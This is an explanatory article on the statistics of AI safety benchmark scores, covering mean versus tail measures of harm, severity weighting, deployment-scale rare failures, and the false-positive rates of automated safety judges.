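# Robust statistics for AI safety scores dominated by rare severe failures

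## Why a few outputs can decide a safety score

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how readily an AI model produces harmful output. Testers send the model a set of prompts, a judge scores each answer for harm, and a formula combines the scores into one figure that developers, customers and regulators can use to compare models. Choosing the formula is a statistical problem because, when a few answers are vastly more harmful than the rest, a plain average depends mostly on how many of those answers happened to appear in the test.

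Robust statistics designs estimates that a few extreme observations cannot greatly change. This is a problem for safety scores because the extreme observations may be the failures the testers were looking for.

### From prompts to one number

*AILuminate*, by Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) for the industry association MLCommons, describes a benchmark with a typical design. A written standard defines 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and specialised advice on matters such as health and law, and sets of prompts test each category. A group of language models, fine-tuned for the task, marks each response as violating the standard or not, and people rate a small percentage of the responses to check the models' accuracy. A grading step then turns the marks into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard.

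An *output* is one response by the tested model to one prompt. The *judge* that rates each output can be a person, a classifier or another language model. The judge's rating is the *harm score*, a number of zero or more that grows with the harm.

In most benchmarks, the harm score takes only two values. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, while only 36 distinguish levels of severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) uses a reasoning model to sort unsafe responses into four levels of harm, from negligible to high, because two models can fail equally often but cause very different amounts of harm.

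A single output can't change a pass/fail safety score much, because the scale ignores severity. In a test of 2,400 outputs, one more failure raises the failure rate by 0.04 percentage points, whether the failure is a rude joke or a workable recipe for a nerve agent. If the scale instead gives severe harm more weight than mild harm, one output can outweigh thousands of others, though how much more weight to give it is contestable.

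### Mean, spread and tail

Suppose each of a model's outputs has a 97.9% chance of being harmless and scoring 0, a 2% chance of being a mild failure and scoring 1, and a 0.1% chance of being a severe failure and scoring 1,000. The numbers in this running example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The *mean harm*, written μ, is the expected harm score of one output drawn from a stated population, here all the outputs the model would give to prompts of the kind under test. To find it, multiply each score by its probability and add:

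μ = 0.979 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.02

Severe failures supply 1.00 of that 1.02. One output in a thousand accounts for 98% of the mean harm.

The *variance*, σ², is the average squared distance of a score from the mean. An equivalent recipe is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean:

σ² = (0.02 × 1² + 0.001 × 1,000²) − 1.02² ≈ 999

The square root of the variance, the *standard deviation* σ, is about 31.6 and has the same units as the harm score. For data that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, σ roughly indicates how far a typical observation lies from the mean. It does not do so here, because 99.9% of outputs lie within 1.02 of the mean and the rest lie almost 999 away.

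A *quantile* is the value that a stated fraction of outputs does not exceed. In the running example, the 50% quantile, or median, is 0, and the 99% and 99.9% quantiles are both 1. A model with the same mild failures but no severe ones would have the same three values.

For safety scores, a distribution is *heavy-tailed* when its rare large values contribute much of its mean or variance. Extreme value theory, the study of maxima and rare large observations, has a stricter definition. It requires the probability of exceeding a level to fall off like a power of that level, and it counts a distribution with a finite maximum as short-tailed (Dell'Aquila and Embrechts, 2006, *Extremes and robustness*). By that definition the running example, which has a maximum of 1,000, is not heavy-tailed. This makes little practical difference for a test of a few thousand outputs, because the problem is how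 much of the total harm comes from outputs that the test rarely samples.

Testers never see μ. They see a sample, and compute an estimate from it. The usual one is the *sample mean*, the plain average of the observed scores. A *confidence statement* says how far off an estimate may be, and how often the statement itself may fail. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, write the requirement for an estimate μ̂ as

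P(|μ̂ − μ| > ε) ≤ δ

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the allowed probability of being wrong. With δ = 0.05, a tester who repeated the whole test many times, with fresh outputs each time, would miss μ by more than ε in at most one repetition in 20. The guarantee belongs to the procedure; it does not give the probability that one published figure is right. Lugosi and Mendelson prefer this criterion to the average squared error, on the ground that an average over all possible samples need not reflect the error in a typical one. For a safety test the upper side matters most, so the useful statement is often an *upper confidence bound*, a number computed from the sample that is at least μ with probability 1 − δ.

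### What 2,400 outputs show

Now let a tester draw 2,400 outputs from the running example and find 2,350 zeros, 48 mild failures and 2 severe ones. The sample mean is

(48 × 1 + 2 × 1,000) / 2,400 ≈ 0.85

which is not far from the true 1.02. That is partly luck. A test of this size meets 2.4 severe failures on average, but any actual test meets a whole number of them, and each one moves the sample mean by 1,000 / 2,400, or about 0.42. With the number of mild failures held at 48, the possible results are these:

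| Severe failures in the sample | Chance (rounded) | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 21% | 1.27 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.69 |
| 5 or more | 10% | 2.10 or more |

An unchanged model could score 0.44 one week and 1.69 the next. If a developer retrains the model and its score falls from 0.85 to 0.44, this evidence shows only that the developer saw one fewer bad output.

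The tester could instead set the two severe outputs aside. The average of the other 2,398 is 48 / 2,398, or about 0.02. This figure is stable, since one mild failure more or fewer changes it by only 0.0004, but it is about one fiftieth of the true mean harm. Including the severe outputs gives an estimate of the right quantity, but that estimate varies widely from one sample to the next.

Real scores are seldom this lopsided, but harm does concentrate in a few outputs. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, used three language models to judge the answers, and reported each model's mean harm score over all prompts and over the worst 5%. We can use those two means to calculate the share of total harm that came from the worst 5%. It was about 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest overall mean, and about 20% for Llama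 3.1 405B, which had the highest. Harm was therefore more concentrated in the safest of these models than in the least safe, as we would expect if safety training removes common failures faster than rare ones, though a comparison of eleven models cannot establish that.

The paper's main results give little support to its stronger claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have nearly equal means (0.46 and 0.45), and their tail figures (3.50 and 3.78) differ by 8%. All eleven models rank in the same order by mean and by tail, except that these two swap places.

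### Error or signal

Much of robust statistics grew out of cases in which setting the extreme values aside is the right thing to do. A thermometer sticks, a clerk types an extra zero, and one wrong entry drags the average away from the truth. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts set out the usual formal picture, in which the data come from a mixture

(1 − ε)F + εG

Here F is the distribution the analyst wants to learn about, G is contamination of any kind, and ε, which earlier meant a margin of error, is now the small fraction of the data that comes from G. In a simulation with 300 observations, contamination of less than 1% was enough to make a robust estimate more accurate than the classical one. The case for robust methods is strong when the extreme values really are contamination.

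The running example fits the same formula, with ε = 0.001, G putting all its weight on the score 1,000, and F covering everything else. An analyst who regards G as contamination wants the mean of F, which is 0.02, while one who regards G as part of the model's behaviour wants the mean of the whole mixture, which is 1.02. Both analysts have the same data, but they can't determine the correct target from the scores alone. It depends on whether the model produced something that harmful or the judge mis-scored a harmless answer.

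Standard rules for spotting outliers do not help with this. *What are outliers in the data?*, from the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, gives a common rule based on the quartiles, the 25% and 75% quantiles. A value is an extreme outlier if it exceeds the upper quartile by more than three times the distance between the quartiles. In the sample of 2,400, both quartiles are 0, so the limit is also 0 and the rule classes all 50 failures, mild and severe, as extreme outliers. Outliers are often bad data but also often carry valuable information, so NIST advises analysts to find out why they appeared and whether similar values are likely to recur before deleting them.

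The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole shows how badly intuition can judge extreme values. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives NASA's side of the story. The agency's software flagged total ozone readings far outside the expected range of 200 to 650 Dobson units. In June 1984, when the team processed the satellite data for the previous September and October, it found very low values over Antarctica. The team first suspected the ageing instrument, soon ruled that out, and then checked the values against data from the South Pole ground station, a trusted source. The station's readings were about twice as high and looked perfectly normal, but they were wrong, presumably because of an operator's mistake. Only the station's data from October 1984 confirmed the satellite readings. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team noticed the anomaly within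 hours and spent the following months waiting for reliable data to compare it with, although textbooks often say that NASA overlooked its low readings until British scientists published theirs in 1985. The flag did no damage because people examined the flagged readings. An automatic rule that dropped unusual readings and kept normal-looking ones would have kept the station's error.

Some statisticians see no real conflict between robustness and an interest in extremes. Dupuis and Victoria-Feser (2006), in *A robust prediction error criterion for Pareto modelling of upper tails*, point out that "extreme" means different things in robust statistics and in the study of extreme values. In robust statistics it means far from the model assumed to have generated most of the data. If the analyst fits a model to the tail itself, large values that agree with that model are not outliers, and a robust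 method leaves them at full weight. This is correct, but it requires enough tail data to fit a model. Dupuis and Victoria-Feser settled on 20 tail observations as a sufficient minimum for their own procedure, and the sample of 2,400 has only two severe failures.

### Why one in a million matters

A failure that occurs once in a thousand outputs, or even once in a million, can still matter because language models handle far more queries in use than in testing. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

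Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, a million queries a day will produce one harmful output per day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, since some days have two or more and others have none. A service with a million queries a day is small by current standards. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If a billion people each sent one query in a day, the same rate would produce about a thousand harmful outputs.

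Angell and colleagues also looked for such failures directly by giving five small open models the 313 forbidden prompts from the public benchmark in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), without using jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the prompts when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

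Judge errors could explain some of that rise. A judge that mislabeled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would, by itself, produce at least one "harmful" answer for about 63% of prompts. Phi-4's lower figures under the same judge suggest that its errors are not generally that frequent. But at these rates, real failures and scoring mistakes are about equally rare, so somebody has to read the outputs to tell them apart.

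An ordinary test will usually contain none of the rarest severe failures. If a failure occurs in one in a million outputs, a sample of 2,400 has about one chance in 400 of including it.

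## Choosing what the score should measure

Testers have to choose what to measure before they choose how to estimate it from 2,400 outputs. They could measure mean harm, count the severe failures, average the worst outputs or predict the single worst one. Different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Five quantities, two models

Let X be the harm score of one output. The main candidates are:

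- the mean harm, μ = E[X]
- the rate of severe failures, P(X ≥ s), where s is the level that counts as severe
- the quantile q(u), the smallest score x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ u
- the tail average over the worst fraction α of outputs, T(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1
- the expected maximum over N independent uses, E[max(X₁, …, X_N)]

The *tail average* has several names in finance, including conditional value at risk (CVaR), tail value at risk (TVaR) and expected shortfall. It equals the mean harm when α = 1 and approaches the largest possible score as α shrinks.

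Compare the running example with a steady model that scores 10.2 on one output in ten and 0 on the rest:

| Quantity | Running example | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Rate of severe failures (1,000 or more) | 0.1% | 0 |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 10.2 |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 10.2 |
| Tail average, worst 10% | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Tail average, worst 1% | 100.9 | 10.2 |
| Expected maximum, 2,400 uses | 909 | 10.2 |

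Mean harm is the right score for estimating total harm. Over a million uses, each model has an expected total harm of 1.02 million. But the mean does not show that the running example produces about a thousand severe failures over those uses, while the steady model produces none.

The rate of severe failures is a suitable measure when there is a fixed tolerance, such as one severe failure in 10,000 outputs. It requires a cut-off, but no judgement about how much worse severe harm is than mild harm. However, harm below the cut-off does not affect the rate, so with a cut-off of 1,000, a model that scored 999 on every output would have a severe-failure rate of zero.

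A limit on average harm still allows outputs to exceed a harm threshold frequently, as Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety*, a study of how to fine-tune a model without making it less safe. For any mean μ, threshold τ above μ and probability p with pτ < μ, a distribution that puts probability p just above τ and the rest at zero has a mean of at most μ but exceeds τ with probability p. The condition pτ < μ also limits how frequent these breaches can be. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative score reaches τ with probability at most μ/τ, so a mean harm of 1.02 allows no more than 0.102% of outputs to reach 1,000. A low mean therefore allows frequent moderate failures, but it rules out frequent catastrophic ones if the scale gives catastrophes a high enough score.

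A quantile works well for a promise about most outputs, such as "99% of outputs score 1 or less", but it can be badly misleading about the worst cases. Both quantiles in the table make the running example look like the safer model, because its severe failures lie beyond both of them.

The tail average corrects this only if α is small enough. In the running example, 97.9% of outputs score zero, so the worst 10% contains all the harm and its average is just the mean divided by 0.1. Similarly, for any α of 2.1% or more, the tail average is the mean divided by α. The worst 1% is more informative because it contains only the severe failures (0.1% of outputs) and some of the mild ones (0.9%). Its average is (0.001 × 1,000 + 0.009 × 1) / 0.01 = 100.9. However, the estimate is no steadier than the sample mean. The worst 1% of 2,400 outputs is 24 outputs, and their average is 84 if the sample contains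 two severe failures and 1 if it contains none.

Abhishek and colleagues define their tail average as the mean of all scores at or above the 95% quantile. This agrees with the integral above when no scores are tied. In the running example, however, the 95% quantile is 0 and no output scores below 0, so their formula averages every score and returns the plain mean, 1.02. When many scores are 0, it is safer to sort the scores and average the top αn.

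The expected maximum is useful to people who must prepare for the worst single event in a period. If one use in 1,000 causes a severe failure that scores 1,000, a batch of N uses contains at least one such failure with probability 1 − 0.999^N. The expected maximum is therefore close to 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^N), which is about 96 for 100 uses and 909 for 2,400. At 10,000 uses it is almost 1,000, as it would be for a model with ten times as many severe failures, so it barely distinguishes the two models. Predicting the expected maximum when scores may exceed any yet observed requires a model of the tail.

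### From severity levels to numbers

All these quantities except the rate and the quantile assume that harm scores are real amounts, so that a score of 10 means ten times the harm of a score of 1. Judges usually only sort outputs into levels such as mild, moderate and severe. This is an *ordinal* scale, which puts the levels in order but doesn't define the distances between them. Averaging the levels requires assigning each one a number, and the choice of numbers can determine the result.

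Suppose the severe failures in the running example count 24, 100 or 1,000 times as much as mild ones. The rival in this table fails mildly on 10% of outputs and never severely:

| Weight of a severe failure | Mean harm, running example | Share from severe failures | Mean harm, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.044 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 83% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 98% | 0.10 |

The running example looks less than half as harmful as its rival at a weight of 24, and ten times as harmful at a weight of 1,000. The order flips at a weight of 80, and more testing cannot establish whether the right weight is above or below that.

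The weight of 24 comes from the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on 100 medical consultation cases and ten reworded variants of each. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and a model could err by recommending a harmful action or omitting a needed one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action called it severe; otherwise it was counted one level lower. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

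Wu and colleagues combined the levels by weighting mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. They ranked the models under a grid of weights and compared each ranking with those under neighbouring weights, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The ratio 1:8:24 was the lowest at which tau reached 0.95. This is a sensible way to keep small changes in the weights from reordering a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one. The search also used models whose severe errors were common. When severe failures occur once in a thousand outputs, mild ones account for nearly half the score even with a severe weight of 24.

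Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, multiply ratings instead. Their benchmark asks for hazardous scientific help, and each answer scores

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

where H is the hazard level of the question (1 to 5), R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, E rates how executable the answer is (1 to 4), and N rates how much it adds to public knowledge (1 to 4). The lowest score for an answer that is not a refusal is 0.25 and the highest is 5, so the worst possible answer counts as much as 20 of the mildest. Nobody decided on 20; it follows from numbering the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on.

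Splitting the judgement into parts made it more consistent. When three experts gave each answer a single overall harm rating, their agreement was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 for executability, 0.77 for added knowledge and 0.83 for the composite. But experts can agree on a score that isn't proportional to harm. Li and colleagues report that research agents, which search and plan on their own, scored 32.3% higher on average than standard models. The agents may well score higher under other weights too, but the 32.3% figure is specific to this scale.

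Scoring an answer by its maximum rating avoids some of the problems of adding ordinal ratings. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, rates six kinds of risky language in medical answers from 0 to 5 and gives each answer its highest rating, because "severity is ordinal, not additive". But Doshi then averages the ratings over three judges and 200 patient questions, so one answer at level 5 (for example, "stop your insulin") counts as much as five at level 1 (for example, trying a saline rinse). The six models' means lie between 1.24 and 1.43, and Doshi concludes that medical fine-tuning does not lower overall risk. Reporting the share of answers at or above each level would have respected the ordinal scale.

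Stretching part of a scale can also change how models compare, even when the outputs stay in the same order. Abhishek and colleagues give each answer a combined harm score H between 0 and 1, then convert it to −log(1 − H), which spreads out the scores near 1. The worst-5% averages of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B are 0.962 and 0.998 on the original scale, and 3.50 and 8.40 on the logarithmic scale. The conversion also reverses the order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B.

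Yu and colleagues found that 14 of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish severity give a principled justification for their levels, based on prior research, industry standards or usage policies. For their own test of mental-health advice, they asked experts for weights and obtained 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for three levels of need.

### How often the choice changes a ranking

Published comparisons show fewer reversals than the invented examples above might suggest. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) made an early case for tail measures in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They combined eight automatic metrics into one score on 5,000 samples and found that tail averages ordered the models more clearly than quantiles did. Flan-T5 came close to last on all their risk-aware rankings but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others. A win rate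 ignores the margin of each win or loss, so a disastrous loss counts the same as a narrow one. That is a good reason to distrust win rates, but it does not show that an ordinary mean would also have ranked Flan-T5 too high.

Abhishek and colleagues found that the mean and the tail average ordered only one pair of models differently. When they resampled the prompts, the tail average separated 80% of model pairs, and most of the doubtful pairs were close neighbours in the ranking, so they recommend sorting models into tiers. They also suggest setting a limit on the tail average and excluding every model above it, which requires no ranking.

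In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models trained to reason step by step with the base models they came from. The reasoning models were worse on safety under both summaries, by 2.9 points on the average over all types of task and by 11.3 points on the worst type alone.

The ranking of individual models in the same data can depend on whether the score uses the average or the worst task. Over the five safety tasks with published results, attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1 38.9% of the time on average and against Gemini 2.5 Pro 42.4% of the time. On copyright violation, the worst task for both models, the order reverses, with 97.1% for o1 and 85.7% for Gemini. Those percentages are consistent with a task of 35 prompts, in which case the two models would differ by only four answers. Chen and colleagues' worst-task figure identifies the task where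 a model fails most often, which may not be the task where its failures do the most harm.

Severity weights can also make little difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a question-answering system for building regulations and found that weighting errors by their safety consequences changed the error rate by only 0.005. Weights and tail measures matter most when models differ in the kind of failure they produce as well as the number. None of these comparisons involved failures as rare as one in a thousand.

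### Which outputs the number describes

Every one of these quantities refers to a population of outputs, and a severe-failure rate of 0.1% can describe very different models. Perhaps every prompt has a 0.1% chance of a severe answer. Or perhaps one prompt in a thousand always gets one and the others never do. If testers ask each prompt once, both models have the same expected rate. If they ask each prompt 1,000 times and count the prompts with at least one severe answer, they will find about 63% for the first model and 0.1% for the second. A report therefore has to state whether its rate is per response or per prompt, and how many times the testers asked. (The same clustering affects how many outputs a test needs.)

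The mix of prompts matters as much. Benchmarks often spread their prompts evenly over hazard categories, while users do not. If category c makes up a share w_c of real use and has mean harm μ_c, the mean harm in deployment is

μ = Σ w_c μ_c

Yu and colleagues propose a simple weighted failure rate, which multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are. They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from one benchmark and frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hate. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common, so the weighted failure rates were about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate. For violence and sexual content, the printed results match the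 formula only if the two categories' frequencies were swapped in the table. Either way, the four weighted rates range from about one in 100,000 to about one in 100, although the model refused more than 80% of requests in every category.

Weighting by use can also make a safety score largely a measure of popularity. Yu and colleagues tested advice to American teenagers and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated that the monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use it. Dividing each burden by the estimated number of conversations reverses the order, giving about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. A health agency needs the total to decide which company to approach first, while a parent choosing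 between the two models needs the figure per conversation.

### Mean harm or the tail

The sum over categories works because means add up. If half of a product's traffic behaves like the running example and half like the steady model, the mean harm is the average of the two means, 1.02. Tail averages don't combine this way. The tail average over the worst 1% of the combined traffic is 59.7, while the average of the two separate tail averages is 55.6. With means, testers can assess categories separately and combine the results later. They can also compare harm with cost. A filter that stopped half the severe failures in the running example would prevent 0.5 units of harm per output, which the developer can compare with the filter's price.

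Yu and colleagues apply such a calculation to copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo and express the result in dollars. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6%, a 1% share of relevant adversarial queries, a 0.2% chance of legal action, 3.6 million queries a year and damages of $31,591. The result is about $13,600 a year, which they round to $10,000 as an order-of-magnitude estimate. However, the damages figure is a mean on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the largest awards. Their high-severity figure, two standard deviations above that mean on the same scale, is $2.9 million. If the logarithms of the awards are normally distributed, the ordinary mean is about $400,000 and the expected liability is roughly thirteen times higher, so mean harm is useful in a cost comparison only if it includes rare, very large losses.

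One reason to use tail measures is that some harm cannot be undone. Many decision makers would rather accept a thousand rude jokes than one usable weapon recipe, even if a scale gave them equal totals. Nitsure and colleagues make this precise with a result from the economics of risk. If one option's tail average is at least as good as another's at every α, every risk-averse decision maker likes it at least as much. The steady model passes this test against the running example because its tail average is equal at every α of 10% or more and lower at every smaller α. Penalising the standard deviation is a more familiar way to express caution, but it carries no such guarantee.

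Risk aversion about single outputs differs from risk aversion about totals. Over a million independent uses, the total harm in the running example has a standard deviation of about 31,600, or 3% of its expected value, so a developer who cares only about the total has little reason to prefer the steady model. The preference makes sense if one severe failure can do damage that a million good answers do not offset, or if failures happen together, for instance because many users learn the same jailbreak.

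Mean harm can reflect irreversible damage if the score gives that damage enough weight. If one weapon recipe is worse than a thousand rude jokes, its weight should be more than a thousand times that of one joke. Being risk-averse about harm scores amounts to raising the weights at the top of the scale and averaging again, so much of the disagreement over whether to use the mean or a tail average is about weights. Tail averages help when people cannot settle those weights, because a model that does at least as well as another at every α also does at least as well under any weights that increase the emphasis on severe harm. When each of two models is better at some values of α, people who weight severe harm differently can reasonably choose different models.

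## Checking extreme scores before aggregating them

In the running example, almost all of the mean harm comes from outputs that score 1,000, so a judge that occasionally gives this score to a harmless output can change the result more than the model does. Suppose a judge catches 90% of severe failures (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other outputs as severe (its *false-positive rate*). The share of outputs it flags is

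0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0059

Real failures account for 0.0009 of the flag rate and false flags for 0.0050, so about 85% of the flags are false. If every flag scores 1,000, the estimated mean harm is about 5.9 instead of 1.02.

The same judge would work well if severe failures were common. If they made up 20% of outputs, it would flag 18.4% of outputs, and only 2% of those flags would be false. When one output in a thousand is a severe failure, the judge's false-positive rate must be below about 0.09% for most of its flags to be real.

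### How often judges are wrong

Published false-positive rates can be far higher than 0.5%. For *SARSteer* (2025), a defence for models that take audio input, annotators labelled 500 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe outputs but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe, or 14%. In all 43, the model had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous.

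False flags are also common in live systems. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe the monitoring of an AI product for schools, where at first only 0.6% of the judges' flags were real. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from monitors that watch AI agents were false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected answers from four open models under attack and had people label 6,642 that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The labelers found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the flags were false. (The paper swaps the percentages for the two groups.) One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to err. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these outputs. But StrongREJECT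 had flagged every output in the selection, so the easy cases were missing, and the result is weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary answers.

Judges also miss harmful outputs. In a check of 270 outputs for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge missed 26 harmful ones, mostly because the harm was subtle. The paper's figure of 9.6% is a share of all 270 outputs. Its other figures imply that about 195 were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of those. Error rates also vary by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor on regulated advice, such as finance, and better on explicit harm, such as violence.

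*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports close agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator on which of 185 responses gave usable harmful content. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, 185 responses are too few to show that Claude's false-positive rate is as low as 0.5%. Even if all of them had been harmless and Claude had flagged none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6% at 95% confidence.

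*SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, calculates what share of flags would be real at assumed failure rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the upper confidence limit of the false-positive rate instead of the observed value. By the same method, a judge with 90% sensitivity and no false flags on 300 harmless outputs could still have a false-positive rate of 1%. If it did, only 8% of its flags would be real at a severe-failure rate of 0.1%.

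### Errors and real failures look alike

The mixture (1 − ε)F + εG introduced earlier is the contamination model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. It treats errors as arbitrary values that occur regardless of the scores they replace. This fits some judge errors well, such as a misplaced decimal point or a reply that the scoring software misreads. Such errors can't be enormous if the judge can only give scores between 0 and 1, as with the five-value judge that Angell and colleagues used. However, a capped scale distorts estimates of the tail.

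The model fits other judge errors badly. The 43 false flags in the *SARSteer* check depended on what the answers contained, so the same kind of answer would probably mislead the judge again. Missed failures depend on the true score, because a judge can only miss a severe failure if there is one. They are also scored as zero, like thousands of other answers, so no outlier rule will find them.

Even when the model fits, the scores don't reveal which extreme values are errors. Compare two situations:

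- The running example, scored by the judge above, has a severe-failure rate of 0.1% and a flag rate of 0.59%.
- Another model has a severe-failure rate of 0.59%, and a perfect judge scores it.

The scores have practically the same distribution in both cases, but the true mean harm is about 1.0 in the first and 5.9 in the second. Any estimator that uses only the scores will give the same typical answer for both, so it must be wrong by about 2.4 or more in at least one of them. A robust estimator that ignores the top 0.6% of scores would return about 0.02, which is too low in both. The testers need to look at the flagged outputs again to get more information.

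### Re-scoring every flagged output

In a test of 2,400 outputs, the judge above flags about 14, of which 2 are real severe failures. Checking 14 outputs is practical even when it requires an expert. Li and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 1.47 hours on each answer about hazardous science, plus 0.62 hours for each round of review. At 1.47 hours each, 14 answers would take about 21 hours, while all 2,400 would take about 3,500.

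A second automated judge is cheaper, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent, it removes nearly all of the 12 false flags and keeps about 90% of the real ones. If it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, six false flags remain and make up about three quarters of the flags that are left.

The evidence on whether judges make the same mistakes is mixed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When all the other judges got an output wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%, but mistakes in the human labels would produce the same pattern. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examined cases in which safety judges changed their verdict after an edit that should have made no difference. For every pair of judges, both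 changed their verdict on less than 20% of the items where at least one did, so this instability largely affects different items for different judges.

Asking the same judge repeatedly averages out random errors but doesn't correct mistakes it makes consistently. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), one judge was usually wrong on a fifth of the checks. A single vote was right on 10.5% of these, and a majority of nine votes was right on none. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a formula assuming independent votes mispredicted the accuracy of same-model juries by 8 to 9 percentage points. Accounting for correlated errors reduced the discrepancy to less than 1 point.

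Re-scoring can still help a great deal. Rohlfs and colleagues flagged an output only when every repeated judge run failed it, chose a suitable judge model for each check, and softened the scoring instructions. These changes raised the share of flags that were real from 0.6% to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a test set of egregious failures. That set had only 12 to 79 cases per check, all designed to be unambiguous. Catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22% for such cases, and subtler failures may be harder to catch.

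People should therefore read any output that still looks severe after automated re-scoring, though their labels aren't perfect either. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters reviewed 240 outputs, chosen partly because automatic judges disagreed about them, and settled on a clear label for only 132. Testers should report ambiguous outputs separately and calculate the score with and without them.

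### A median across judges, not across outputs

Taking the median of several judges' scores for one output limits the effect of a single bad judge. If five judges score an answer 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 0, the median is 1,000, and the answer keeps its full weight in the average. Taking the median over all outputs, however, discards rare failures. In the running example, the median of all 2,400 scores is 0 no matter how accurate the judges are.

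In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had one language model answer 3,000 medical questions. Five models, including the one that wrote the answers, scored each of the 2,849 usable answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. The system takes the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and calls an answer critical if any of the seven medians reaches 0.4. It then counts the critical answers instead of taking a median across answers, so rare failures still appear in the result. It called 13.4% of answers critical on clinical cases from a US medical exam and 2.9% on questions about research abstracts.

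The median is useful here because some judges scored particular harms consistently high or low. One scored social harm at about twice the panel's mean, and another scored factual harm at 0.4 times the mean. But Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa overstate the protection when they write that two unreliable judges cannot corrupt the verdict. If two of five judges are unreliable, the median is only guaranteed to stay within the range of the three reliable scores. Suppose those are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their median is 0.3, but two faulty scores of 1.0 raise the panel's median to 0.6, and the answer is then classified as critical.

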